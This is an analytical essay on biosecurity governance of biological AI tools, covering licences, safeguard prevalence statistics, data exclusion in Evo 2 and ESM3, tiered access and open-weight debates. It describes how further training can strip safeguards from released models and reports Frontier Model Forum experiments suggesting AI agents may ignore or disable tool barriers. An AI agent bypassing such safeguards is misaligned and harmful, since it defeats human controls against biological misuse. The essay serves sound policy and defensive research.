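A non-commercial licence mainly deters people who worry about being sued. Suppose the university group behind Coldwash, the invented enzyme-design tool, releases its weights under such a licence. A detergent manufacturer that ignored the licence would have to sell the resulting enzyme in shops, where the group might notice it. The manufacturer is also easy to find and has money and a reputation to lose, so it will probably pay for permission or use another model. If someone downloads the weights anonymously and runs them at home, the group won't know.

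The terms may not bind everyone who has the file. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights, which are numbers produced by a training program. Google DeepMind's terms for AlphaGenome license "any intellectual property rights we have", which leaves that question open. If copyright doesn't apply, the developer may have to rely on contract law, and a contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it, not someone who obtained a leaked copy. AlphaFold 3's request form helps show who agreed, because each applicant accepts the terms under a name.

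The penalty for breaching a licence is small compared with the harm that worries biosecurity researchers. Developing a biological weapon is already a serious crime in many countries, and someone willing to risk prison is unlikely to be deterred by a lawsuit over a software licence.

Non-commercial terms are particularly unsuitable for preventing misuse, because they restrict users according to their business model. A company developing vaccines can't use the AlphaFold 3 weights, while a government laboratory can apply for them whatever it works on. Google can reject the laboratory's application, but then the protection comes from gated access rather than the licence. A clause against misuse addresses the risk more directly, but a developer who adds one can't use a standard open-source licence, because those allow use for any purpose.

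Licences have some value against misuse. A developer who holds the rights can ask hosting sites to take down unauthorised copies, which makes the model a little harder to find. The University of Hong Kong's instructions suggest that institutions take the terms seriously. If someone discovered a dangerous ability in AlphaGenome, Google could revoke its permission. Downloaded copies would remain on people's computers, but most reputable laboratories would presumably stop using the model. Evo 2's developers couldn't revoke permission for the version they have already released, because the Apache licence's copyright grant is irrevocable.

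Licences may protect developers better than they protect the public. Moulange and colleagues note that virtually all open-source licences absolve developers of liability for misuse, which they see as an obstacle to holding developers legally responsible. AlphaFold 3's users, for instance, assume all risks of using it. The obstacle may be smaller than they suggest, because a disclaimer is part of an arrangement between the developer and the user, and a person harmed by someone else's misuse of the tool never accepted it. Legislators could also override such disclaimers.

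Governments issue a different kind of licence for exporting sensitive goods and technology. Moulange and colleagues reported in 2023 that US Commerce Department rules exempt most software that its developers have posted publicly online. The State Department's rules have no matching exemption, and it was unclear how either set of rules applied to biological design tools. Manlangit and colleagues found in 2026 that the Commerce Department's control list doesn't clearly cover model weights, although no legal expert had independently checked their reading. Even if the department added weights to the list, the exemption for published software could mean that a developer would need a licence to send a model privately to one foreign laboratory, but not to post it online for any laboratory to download.

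## How many tools carry safeguards, and do these survive open release?

Few developers of biological AI tools report any safeguard, meaning a concrete measure against misuse, such as removing dangerous training data, filtering outputs or restricting access. In Epoch AI's 2026 database, 3.2% of models have one, or 1.4% if frontier LLMs are excluded. Some kinds of safeguard stop working once anyone can download the weights. The low figures are hard to judge because many of these tools may not need a safeguard.

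### The origin of "3% of 375"

The often-quoted figure that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any form of safeguard comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report cites the January 2025 announcement by Villalobos and Atanasov, who don't mention 375 models. They wrote that "fewer than 3%" of over 360 models had safeguards, which means ten or eleven models at most.

The 375 is probably a later total from Epoch AI's live database, which passed that number between June 2025 and May 2026. Someone seems to have combined it with the earlier percentage. This makes little difference, since eleven models out of 375 would still be 2.9%. Changing "fewer than 3%" to "3%" matters slightly more, because the original wording could also describe a share of 1%.

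### The 2026 figures with and without frontier LLMs

The counts below are reconstructed from Epoch AI's percentages, which seem to fit only one set of whole numbers. For example, only 38 out of 1,196 rounds to 3.2%. "Biology-specific" here means everything in the database except frontier LLMs.

| | All models | Frontier LLMs | Biology-specific models |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the database | 1,196 | 22 | 1,174 |
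| With a safeguard | 38 (3.2%) | 21 (95%) | 17 (1.4%) |
| With a risk assessment | 30 (2.5%) | 18 (82%) | 12 (1.0%) |
| With a risk-related evaluation | 28 (2.3%) | 19 (86%) | 9 (0.8%) |

A risk assessment is a formal process before release, such as a documented risk analysis or a consultation with biosecurity experts. A risk-related evaluation tests whether the model can do something worrying. Epoch AI names the genome model Evo 2 and Google's research agent AI Co-Scientist as examples of biology-specific models whose developers adopted such practices.

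Frontier LLMs make up less than 2% of the database but 55% of the models with safeguards, so including them more than doubles the headline rate. The rate therefore depends on how many of them the staff chose to add. With twice as many frontier LLMs, equally well protected, it would have been 4.8% without any change to the protein designers or genome models. The 1.4% figure, which excludes frontier LLMs, better describes specialised tools.

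Safeguards are more common among the 72 notable models, 25 of which (35%) have them. At most 21 of those 25 are frontier LLMs, so at least four are biology-specific. If the notable models include all 22 frontier LLMs, 8% of the notable biology-specific models have a safeguard, compared with 1.2% of the others. Villalobos and Atanasov noticed a similar pattern in the 2025 count, where the most capable models, such as ESM3 and AlphaFold 3, tended to have more safeguards.

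Part of that difference may arise because a person checked only the notable models for safeguards that Gemini had missed. But missed safeguards are unlikely to change the overall rate much. If Gemini missed as many safeguards among the less prominent biology-specific models as it found, the rate for all biology-specific models would rise from 1.4% to 2.6%.

The two counts, 3% and 1.4%, are too different in method to show a decline. The 2025 count consists mostly of prominent models, and Villalobos and Atanasov included risk evaluations among the safeguards. Adding the nine biology-specific models with evaluations to the 2026 count would raise it from 17 models to at most 26, or 2.2%.

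### What counted as a safeguard

For the 2026 count, Epoch AI told Gemini to record a safeguard only if the paper described a concrete action. Gemini recorded separately whether the developers acknowledged a risk of misuse. The table applies these rules to statements from a paper about Coldwash, the fictional enzyme-design tool.

| Statement in the paper | How it counts |
|---|---|
| "Protein design tools could be misused." | Acknowledgement of risk only |
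| "We believe the benefits of release outweigh the risks." | Not a safeguard, because it is a justification |
| "We discarded duplicate sequences." | Not a safeguard, because it is ordinary data cleaning |
| "We removed toxin sequences for safety reasons." | Safeguard in the training data |
| "We consulted on biosecurity." | Not a safeguard, because it describes no measure |
| "Before release, two named biosecurity experts reviewed our documented risk analysis." | Risk assessment |
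| "Outside specialists tested the model for misuse before release." | Risk-related evaluation |

Under these rules, a developer's good intentions don't count as a safeguard. For instance, in March 2024 researchers in protein design published ten commitments on responsible development, which had 186 signatories by April 2025, according to the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC). Signing is a promise about future conduct, so the database wouldn't record it as a safeguard for any particular model.

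Epoch AI's rules also mean that the safeguard figure groups some careful developers with those who never considered misuse. *Protein Set Transformer* presents a model for studying the variety of viruses in nature. Its developers found that only 0.2% of the viruses in their training data infect humans, and judged the biosecurity risk to be low. Under the rules, this would probably count as acknowledging a risk without a safeguard, and perhaps not as a formal risk assessment either, although the developers might be right that their model needs no protection.

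Gemini could not have found a filter that a company described on its website but not in the paper. Some developers may say little about their safeguards because a detailed description could help someone get around them.

### Where the instructions and the results differ

The published instructions to Gemini list four types of safeguard: removing hazardous training data, evaluating the model before release, assessing its risks before release, and "post-training safety techniques". Epoch AI's results use different categories, which include access restrictions and inference-time filtering (checking requests or outputs while people use the model). The results list evaluations and risk assessments separately from safeguards.

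The most important mismatch is that Gemini's instructions have no category for access restrictions, which Epoch AI names as a relevant safeguard and reports for frontier LLMs. Staff could have added these restrictions when they checked the notable models by hand. But Gemini had no instruction to flag a little-known biology tool for staff to check if the developer's only precaution was vetting every user. The 1.4% may therefore leave out some tools with restricted access. The instructions also have no category for licence clauses against misuse or for watermarks, which are hidden marks that show which model produced a design.

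The instructions count output filters as a post-training technique, along with training a model to refuse certain requests, but the results list filtering as a separate category. Staff may have separated filters from the other techniques when they checked each flagged safeguard, but the published method doesn't describe this. If they did so inconsistently, some of the biology-specific models listed under post-training techniques may really have a filter on a server.

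Epoch AI published two sets of instructions that cover safeguards, one for listing the safeguards of each model and the other for listing those of the paper as a whole. If a paper presents several versions of a model but describes a safeguard for only one, answers for the whole paper could wrongly attribute it to every version. The manual check should have caught such errors, but Epoch AI doesn't explain how it combined the two sets of answers.

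### Filters for chatbots, altered models for biology

Developers of frontier LLMs mostly control how people use a model, while developers of biology-specific models mostly change the model itself. The percentages in the table are Epoch AI's, and the counts are again reconstructed. Epoch AI gives no figure for the empty cells.

| Type of safeguard | Frontier LLMs with safeguards (21) | Biology-specific models with safeguards (17) |
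|---|---|---|
| Inference-time filtering | 20 (95%) | 1 (6%) |
| Access restrictions | 13 (62%) | |
| Post-training techniques | | 11 (65%) |
| Removal of training data | | 6 (35%) |

At least 12 of the 21 frontier LLMs must have both filtering and access restrictions, because the counts for the two add up to 33. The three counts for biology-specific models add up to only 18, so if each of the 17 models has at least one of these three types of safeguard, only one model has two. Most of these models would then have none of the three left if one failed, though they might still have access restrictions.

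The difference is partly due to how developers release their models. A developer can filter requests reliably only on a server it controls. AlphaFold 3's web server, for example, does not allow predictions for certain viral proteins. Most academic groups don't run such a server, and a group that only posts its code and weights can't reliably filter requests.

Chan and colleagues also point out that the methods used to make general-purpose models behave safely transfer poorly to biological ones. One likely reason is that chatbot users usually describe what they want in words, which gives some evidence of their purpose, while a protein model may receive only a sequence or a shape. A vaccine researcher and someone with bad intentions could enter the same input, and the model would have no conversation to help distinguish them.

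### What data exclusion did to Evo 2 and ESM3

Evo 2 learned to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence by training on 9.3 trillion letters. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi) but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria.

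To check whether the exclusion had worked, they first measured Evo 2's perplexity on the excluded kind of virus. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each letter. A model that guessed evenly among DNA's four letters would score 4, and one that always predicted the right letter with certainty would score 1. Evo 2's perplexity was high on these viruses, so it had learned little about their genomes.

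In the other check, which was closer to a practical task, Brixi and colleagues compared Evo 2's scores for mutated proteins from human viruses with measurements of the proteins' fitness, roughly how well they function. They found no correlation, although Evo 2 predicts the effects of mutations well for many bacterial and human proteins. This is better evidence that the safeguard worked than a statement that the developers removed some data, because a model can sometimes learn about an excluded subject from related examples.

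Other descriptions of the exclusion are less exact. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025) refers to pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, refer to viruses that can infect human cells. A survey relying on either description would record the same type of safeguard, but a reader might misunderstand what the safeguard covered.

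ESM3 allows a more direct comparison because its developers trained similar small models with and without filtering the training data. According to EBRC, the developers filtered the open version's training data to remove sequences resembling potentially concerning proteins, including proteins unique to viruses. They also removed its ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins. The open version was significantly worse than the unfiltered small model at predicting the fitness of viral proteins, but its general performance was not significantly affected.

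This kind of exclusion does little harm to models whose main uses have little to do with the missing data, but it does more harm to others. Researchers need data on human pathogens to develop vaccines and treatments, and experts interviewed for the Nuclear Threat Initiative said that removing data can harm a model's general performance, especially where data is already scarce. Epoch AI found 38 models trained on GISAID, a shared database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. Excluding viruses would defeat the purpose of many of these models, so a developer who wanted a safeguard would need a different kind.

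### After the weights are public

Evo 2's developers published its weights, code and training data, so it can count in the database both as a model with a safeguard and as one of the most open models in biology. Epoch AI, EBRC, and Chan and colleagues note that once weights are public, further training can restore excluded abilities, at least in part. The test results from Brixi and colleagues therefore describe the model they released and may not hold for models that others build from it.

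How much of a safeguard remains depends on where it operates.

| Safeguard | Where it operates | After public release of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of requests and outputs | Usually the developer's server | Protects only people's use of that server |
| Access restrictions | The point where users obtain the model | No longer limit who can have it |
| Training a model to refuse | The weights | Goes with each copy, but users can alter the copy |
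| Removal of training data | The weights, which lack the knowledge | Goes with each copy, but users can alter the copy |
| Evaluation or risk assessment | The decision whether to release | Remains valid only for the version examined |

EBRC concludes that filtering the training data is effective only together with controls on access to the final model and its weights, and that developers shouldn't rely on it as their main protection. That seems right for determined and skilled users. But filtering still has some value in an open model, because getting much help with the excluded subject takes additional work and the skill to do it.

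This barrier may get lower. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, warns that AI agents may help users restore abilities that developers had removed. If so, the protection an exclusion provides depends partly on what other AI systems can do, and a developer can't determine it just by testing the tool at release.

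Researchers are working on sturdier safeguards. Chan and colleagues mention weight-locking, which aims to limit how much further training can restore hazardous abilities. Epoch AI thinks there may be technical limits to how secure an open-weight model can be. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many existing safeguards have not been thoroughly tested.

The surveys don't measure whether safeguards work or whether they survive open release. Epoch AI recorded only whether a model had a safeguard, not how effective it was, so a model with heavily tested filters counts the same as one with a single untested data exclusion. It also doesn't report how many of the 17 biology-specific models with safeguards have open weights. Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3 do, so the number is probably at least two. The full number would show how many of the safeguards depend on users not modifying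 the model.

Other protections lie outside the model. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which can work whichever model the customer used. EBRC reports that several protein designers prefer to focus on this stage, because a design on a computer can't harm anyone until somebody makes it. EBRC accepts the point but considers it safer to catch problems earlier as well. The 2026 count lists a developer who relies entirely on DNA screening as having no safeguard.

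### How many tools need one?

Whether a rate of 1.4% is alarming or reasonable depends on how many biological AI tools are dangerous. A model that predicts whether a possible drug will dissolve in water probably needs no safeguard. Protein engineering and small biomolecule design together account for nearly half of the 2026 database, and many of their models do similarly routine work. EBRC thinks managed access may be unnecessary for the large majority of current tools.

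The table shows how much the protection rate depends on the number of tools that need protection. It assumes that all 17 protected biology-specific models need it, so each rate is the highest possible.

| Share of biology-specific models that need a safeguard | Number of models | Share of those that have one |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 23 | 74% |
| 10% | 117 | 15% |
| 50% | 587 | 3% |
| 100% | 1,174 | 1.4% |

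Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. If it is the first, developers protect most of the tools that need safeguards. If it is the second, about 100 tools lack a safeguard they should have, which is serious but few enough for funders and journals to follow up.

The most informative figure would be the share of tools with safeguards among those whose abilities could contribute to serious harm. Trump and colleagues support a proposal to focus evaluations on such abilities, which would identify these tools. The Global Risk Index team could report how many of its most capable finalists have each type of safeguard, without naming the tools. It should choose them by capability score, because the Red rating also reflects availability and could exclude a tool because its safeguard worked.

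A denominator of all tools makes more sense for measuring how many developers have considered the risk at all, because someone has to look at a tool, however briefly, to know that it needs no safeguard. But counting only documented risk assessments, which 1.0% of biology-specific models have, is too strict, because a formal assessment would be excessive for a solubility predictor. A short check like the one behind *Protein Set Transformer* may be enough for many tools, and a survey could count such checks separately.

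Epoch AI could also publish two more modest figures from information it already has. One is the share of models with safeguards in each category, especially pathogen property prediction. The other is the share among models whose developers acknowledged a risk of misuse, which would show how often stated concern leads to action. This second figure would need careful reading, because developers could raise it by no longer mentioning risks they didn't intend to address.

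## What have the figures been used to argue, and do they support it?

Writers have used the survey figures to argue for restricting biological AI tools and to argue that restriction is nearly hopeless. The surveys can support part of either case, because they measure how often developers release code or weights and how often they report safeguards. They can't show whether a tool helps anyone cause harm, or whether restricting it would prevent that harm. Some figures also changed as people repeated them.

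### How the numbers travelled

Many people who know the 61.5% and 3% figures probably learned them from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI published on 3 February 2026 with contributions from over 100 experts. The report states that 23% of the highest-performing tools have high misuse potential, that 61.5% of those are fully open source, and that 3% of 375 tools have any safeguards.

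The 23% and 61.5% figures are given without the sample size. The Global Risk Index team rated 57 tools and found 13 of them (23%) worrying, and eight of those 13 (61.5%) were fully open. Readers who know that the team found over 1,000 tools could easily apply the percentages to all of them and get about 260 worrying tools, 160 of them fully open, but the team never scored most of those tools. "Highest-performing" is also slightly wrong, because the team chose its finalists partly for variety.

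The figures in the two sentences describe different sets of tools, so they don't show that the most worrying tools are both open and unprotected, although reading them side by side suggests it. The original "fewer than 3%" of over 360 models could mean ten models with safeguards, and those could include anywhere from none to all eight of the fully open Red tools.

Lack of space probably explains these omissions better than misunderstanding does, since Richard Moulange worked on the index and also belonged to the safety report's writing group. The claim in the same chapter's key points that "most biological AI tools are open-weight" is harder to defend, because no survey of the whole field supports it. Epoch AI later reported public weights for 23% of the models in its 2026 database, and the true share is probably between a third and a half. The claim may well be true of famous tools. It matters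 because the safety report uses it to explain why governments would struggle to restrict harmful uses without hampering legitimate research.

Three pieces from the same week repeated the figures. *The Race We're Losing* (2026), a post on a personal blog, credits RAND Europe and appeared the day before the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The other two draw on the safety report. They are *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia author, and Fattahi's (2026) analysis of the report for the British policy institute BISI. The table compares their wording with RAND's page about its planned observatory, which gives the number of Red tools but not the share that are open.

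| Text | Tools described | Gives the 57 or the 13 | Date given for the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | "Highest-performing tools" | No | "Recent" |
| *The Race We're Losing* | "Highest-risk tools" | No | None |
| *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* | "Highest-performing" tools | No | "Now" |
| Fattahi | "Highest-performing" tools | No | None |
| RAND | "57 state-of-the-art tools" | Yes, both | "Prior" work |

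The most misleading word in *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* is "now", which appears under a heading about what changed between 2025 and 2026. It implies a change, but nobody had measured an earlier share of high-concern tools for comparison. The 3% figure in the same passage can't show a change since the previous safety report either, because it dates from January 2025, the month that report came out.

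*The Race We're Losing* puts its figures under the heading "82.5% Open Source", but 82.5% is the share of finalists with at least one open component. It also reports no correlation between a tool's risk level and its safeguards. The finding that Chan and colleagues attribute to the index is about accessibility, not safeguards.

The safety report calls restriction "difficult", but Fattahi and the University of Virginia post both call meaningful restriction "nearly impossible" without harm to research. The percentages don't justify the stronger wording. Five of the 13 Red tools were not fully open, so their developers may still be able to limit access to some of them.

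Other writers left out the percentages. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, says in the summary of its article *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* (2025) that "many" high-risk tools are fully open source. If this refers to the index, "many" means eight. The Frontier Model Forum cites the index only to support general points, such as advice to consider a tool's maturity when judging its risk. This is a safer use of the index, because the study covered only 57 tools.

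The figure in Epoch AI's newer database falls from 3.2% to 1.4% when frontier LLMs are excluded, so the similarity between 3.2% and the old 3% may be misleading.

### The case for tiered access

In January 2026, Carter and Butchello argued for managing access because oversight is lost after a full release, an argument that doesn't depend on any of these percentages. They would allow full release only at the lowest of their four risk levels. Biologists already accept similar checks on access elsewhere. GISAID, for example, requires users to register with an institutional email address. Microsoft and a biosecurity non-profit recently set up tiered access to sensitive data and tools from a study of DNA screening.

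Carter and Butchello's framework also rewards developers who keep a model on a server and offer it through an API, by letting them apply the looser user checks meant for a lower risk level. They want funders to support these developers with free or cheap computing. A risky tool could then end up with more users than it would have had as a gated download.

Surveys can help estimate how many higher-risk models managed access could still cover. No survey has sorted the whole field by risk, so this example assumes that 10% of the 1,174 biology-specific models in Epoch AI's 2026 database, or about 117, belong above the lowest risk level. If they are as open as the rest, and between a third and a half of all the models have public weights, then 40 to 60 of them can no longer be recalled. Managed access could still cover the other 60 to 80, and any that developers build next.

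A survey cannot show that managed access prevents misuse. Carter and Butchello based their managed-access framework on six interviews about existing or proposed access schemes, 15 more about the framework, and an online workshop. These are reasonable evidence about whether developers could run such a system, but evidence about its security would have to come from other sources, such as records of refused applications or tests in which authorised testers try to get past the checks.

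Sentinel Bio paid for both of Epoch AI's databases and for the framework. Toby Webster and Cassidy Nelson, who worked on the index, also gave feedback on the framework. The surveys and the framework are therefore not independent sources for the concerns they share, though this doesn't make the proposal wrong.

RAND's August 2026 report includes tiered access as one of several layers of defence. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, RAND proposes nine measures, including managing access to tools and data, disrupting access to materials, and detecting misuse early. RAND also treats public health preparedness as a deterrent. Steph Guerra, the lead author, told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". In the opinion piece *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) calls for a layered defence before AI-enabled weapons capabilities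 become undeniable. The strength of this argument for precaution depends on a forecast about those capabilities.

Guerra worries more about open tools and data from universities and research institutes than about companies' proprietary ones. The surveys support part of this. Universities built most of the publicly documented models, but nobody has shown that they release theirs more openly than companies do. The concern about data is better supported, since hundreds of developers trained their models on public databases.

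Restricting data would help only if the dangerous abilities come from the restricted data. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* treats this as an open question. All organisms share ancestors, so a model might learn something about pathogens from their distant relatives. If it learns a lot that way, closing a few viral datasets would achieve little. The tests on Evo 2 and ESM3 suggest that excluding viral data weakens a model on viral tasks, at least until someone trains it further. Researchers could investigate where the abilities come from by training otherwise identical models on different data, but not by counting how many developers share their data.

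A high rate of open release can also justify opposite policies. If most of the worrying tools are already public, a government might hurry to restrict the next ones, or it might decide that restriction has failed and spend the money on DNA screening instead. The better choice depends largely on how much more capable the next tools will be than the public ones. RAND's layered approach avoids relying on a single answer, but it costs more.

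### The case for keeping tools open

In June 2026, Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* summarised a *Nature* feature on the dispute. Rosetta Commons is a network of research groups that develop protein-modelling software, so restrictions would burden its members. Many scientists in the debate argue that biological AI helps defenders more than attackers, because the same software can speed up the design of antitoxins, diagnostic tests and treatments.

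The surveys offer some evidence that open tools are useful. For example, Epoch AI's 2026 database includes 58 models fine-tuned from ESM-2. But the database doesn't record what people used those models for, so it can't show how many contributed to a vaccine, let alone whether defenders gained more than attackers.

The defensive argument also supports building these tools more than it supports releasing them to everyone. A recognised vaccine laboratory would still get the tool under a tiered system, so unrestricted release helps only researchers whom the checks would exclude, delay or deter. Rosetta Commons reports warnings that poorly designed safeguards could hold back such researchers in under-resourced places, where scientists rely on open-source software to study and counter disease.

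Carter and Butchello share this concern, and make equitable access one of their two central principles. Their preferred remedy, an API, needs a reliable connection and a host that keeps paying for the server, whereas a downloaded model keeps working after its developers stop supporting it. Finding out how many people this affects would require a study of users. The Global Risk Index found tools from 76 countries, but those are where the developers work, and users may be elsewhere. Download records would be better evidence, as would a survey of laboratories that had applied for gated models.

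Reproducibility is a separate reason for openness, and was the main issue in the dispute over AlphaFold 3. An inventory can contribute more to this argument. Eaves and colleagues found everything they needed for only 17 of the 50 binding predictors they audited, which is a good argument for releasing low-risk tools more completely. For a high-risk tool, a journal could arrange private access for its reviewers, but scientists who wanted to check the result later would still have to apply for access.

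### Doubts about the size of the risk

Restrictions make sense only if biological AI materially increases the existing danger. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the public evidence and concluded that neither the language models nor the biological tools of the time posed an immediate risk. They found the studies immature and often speculative.

The evidence on language models came largely from trials in which participants planned a hypothetical attack with or without a chatbot. A RAND trial with 45 participants and an OpenAI trial with 100 found that chatbots gave no statistically significant advantage over internet access alone. Trials this small can miss a real effect. If OpenAI split its participants evenly, the two groups had to differ by about 0.4 standard deviations for the result to count as significant.

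For biological tools, Peppin and colleagues pointed to scientific limits, such as that AlphaFold's predicted structures had worked less well in drug design than structures measured by experiment. They also stressed that someone who has information and designs must still obtain materials and equipment and do difficult laboratory work.

Newer evidence has made part of this out of date. According to the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), controlled trials have shown that people with modest scientific backgrounds produce significantly stronger plans when they can use a frontier model. Brent and McKelvey had already argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that general-purpose models could guide a motivated user. However, Teran reports that AI does not yet significantly help novices with hands-on laboratory tasks,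 though it helps substantially with computational biology.

These studies concern general-purpose models, so they are weak evidence about the specialised tools that the surveys mostly cover. Researchers have used a biological model to generate the genome of a working virus that infects bacteria. *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, from the vaccine alliance Gavi, calls this significant but says it doesn't show that AI can design a pandemic virus. In spring 2026, Teran described recent progress in biological tools as steady and incremental. This partly supports Peppin and colleagues, although steady progress since 2024 could still add up to a lot.

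The Global Risk Index doesn't refute Peppin and colleagues, because its Red ratings record experts' judgments after reviewing the tools, and they want controlled experiments that take the whole chain into account. But they also recommend paying more attention to models built for biology and less to general-purpose models as a class, and an inventory is a sensible place to start.

The 61.5% is good news if the Red tools add little to what a malicious person could already do, because scientists can freely use eight of them. If the tools add a great deal, those eight releases were serious mistakes.

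### What capable AI agents would change

The Frontier Model Forum warns in its July 2026 brief that AI agents may increasingly be able to approximate some functions of a restricted tool using published papers, documentation, benchmark data and open-source software. It therefore questions an assumption that people usually make when debating access, that withholding a tool keeps its abilities from others.

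Rivals needed months to rebuild Coldwash, the invented enzyme designer, when its developers published only a paper. If an agent could write the code from the paper, gather public training data and manage the training for roughly ten thousand dollars, withholding the weights would delay a rival by perhaps a week. But if Coldwash had been trained on a detergent company's private measurements, the agent couldn't obtain them, and its copy would probably be worse.

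This would mean that supporters of tiered access gain less from restricting any one tool. They could try to restrict the papers and data as well, which would do much more harm to science, or put controls elsewhere. The Forum suggests extra authorisation, logging and human review when agents carry out higher-risk biological work, along with DNA screening. It also reports experiments suggesting that barriers built into individual tools are unlikely to be enough, because agents may ignore or disable them.

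Supporters of openness could reasonably reply that withholding weights achieves little if an agent can approximate them. But capable agents would weaken their argument that few people have the skill to use these tools. Agents can already do some of the work of choosing and operating biological tools, according to evaluations that the Forum cites. Every open release could therefore become usable by many more people, including the under-resourced scientists whom openness is meant to help and the novices whom biosecurity researchers worry about.

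There is stronger evidence that agents can operate tools than that they can rebuild them. The Forum presents rebuilding as a possibility and asks developers to test for it. Several of its proposals would also leave its member companies in charge of the controls. Still, general-purpose models are starting to do the work of specialised tools. Axios reports that Anthropic's Claude designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, and that the company does not make such abilities generally available in its most capable model. A survey would list Claude as a single frontier LLM, no matter how many specialised tools it could replace.

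Researchers could test the Forum's warning on harmless tools, such as solubility predictors. They would give an agent a tool's paper and any public data, but not its code or weights, ask it to rebuild the tool, and compare the result with the original. If the rebuilt tools usually performed nearly as well, the share of models with public weights would greatly understate how widely available those abilities are.
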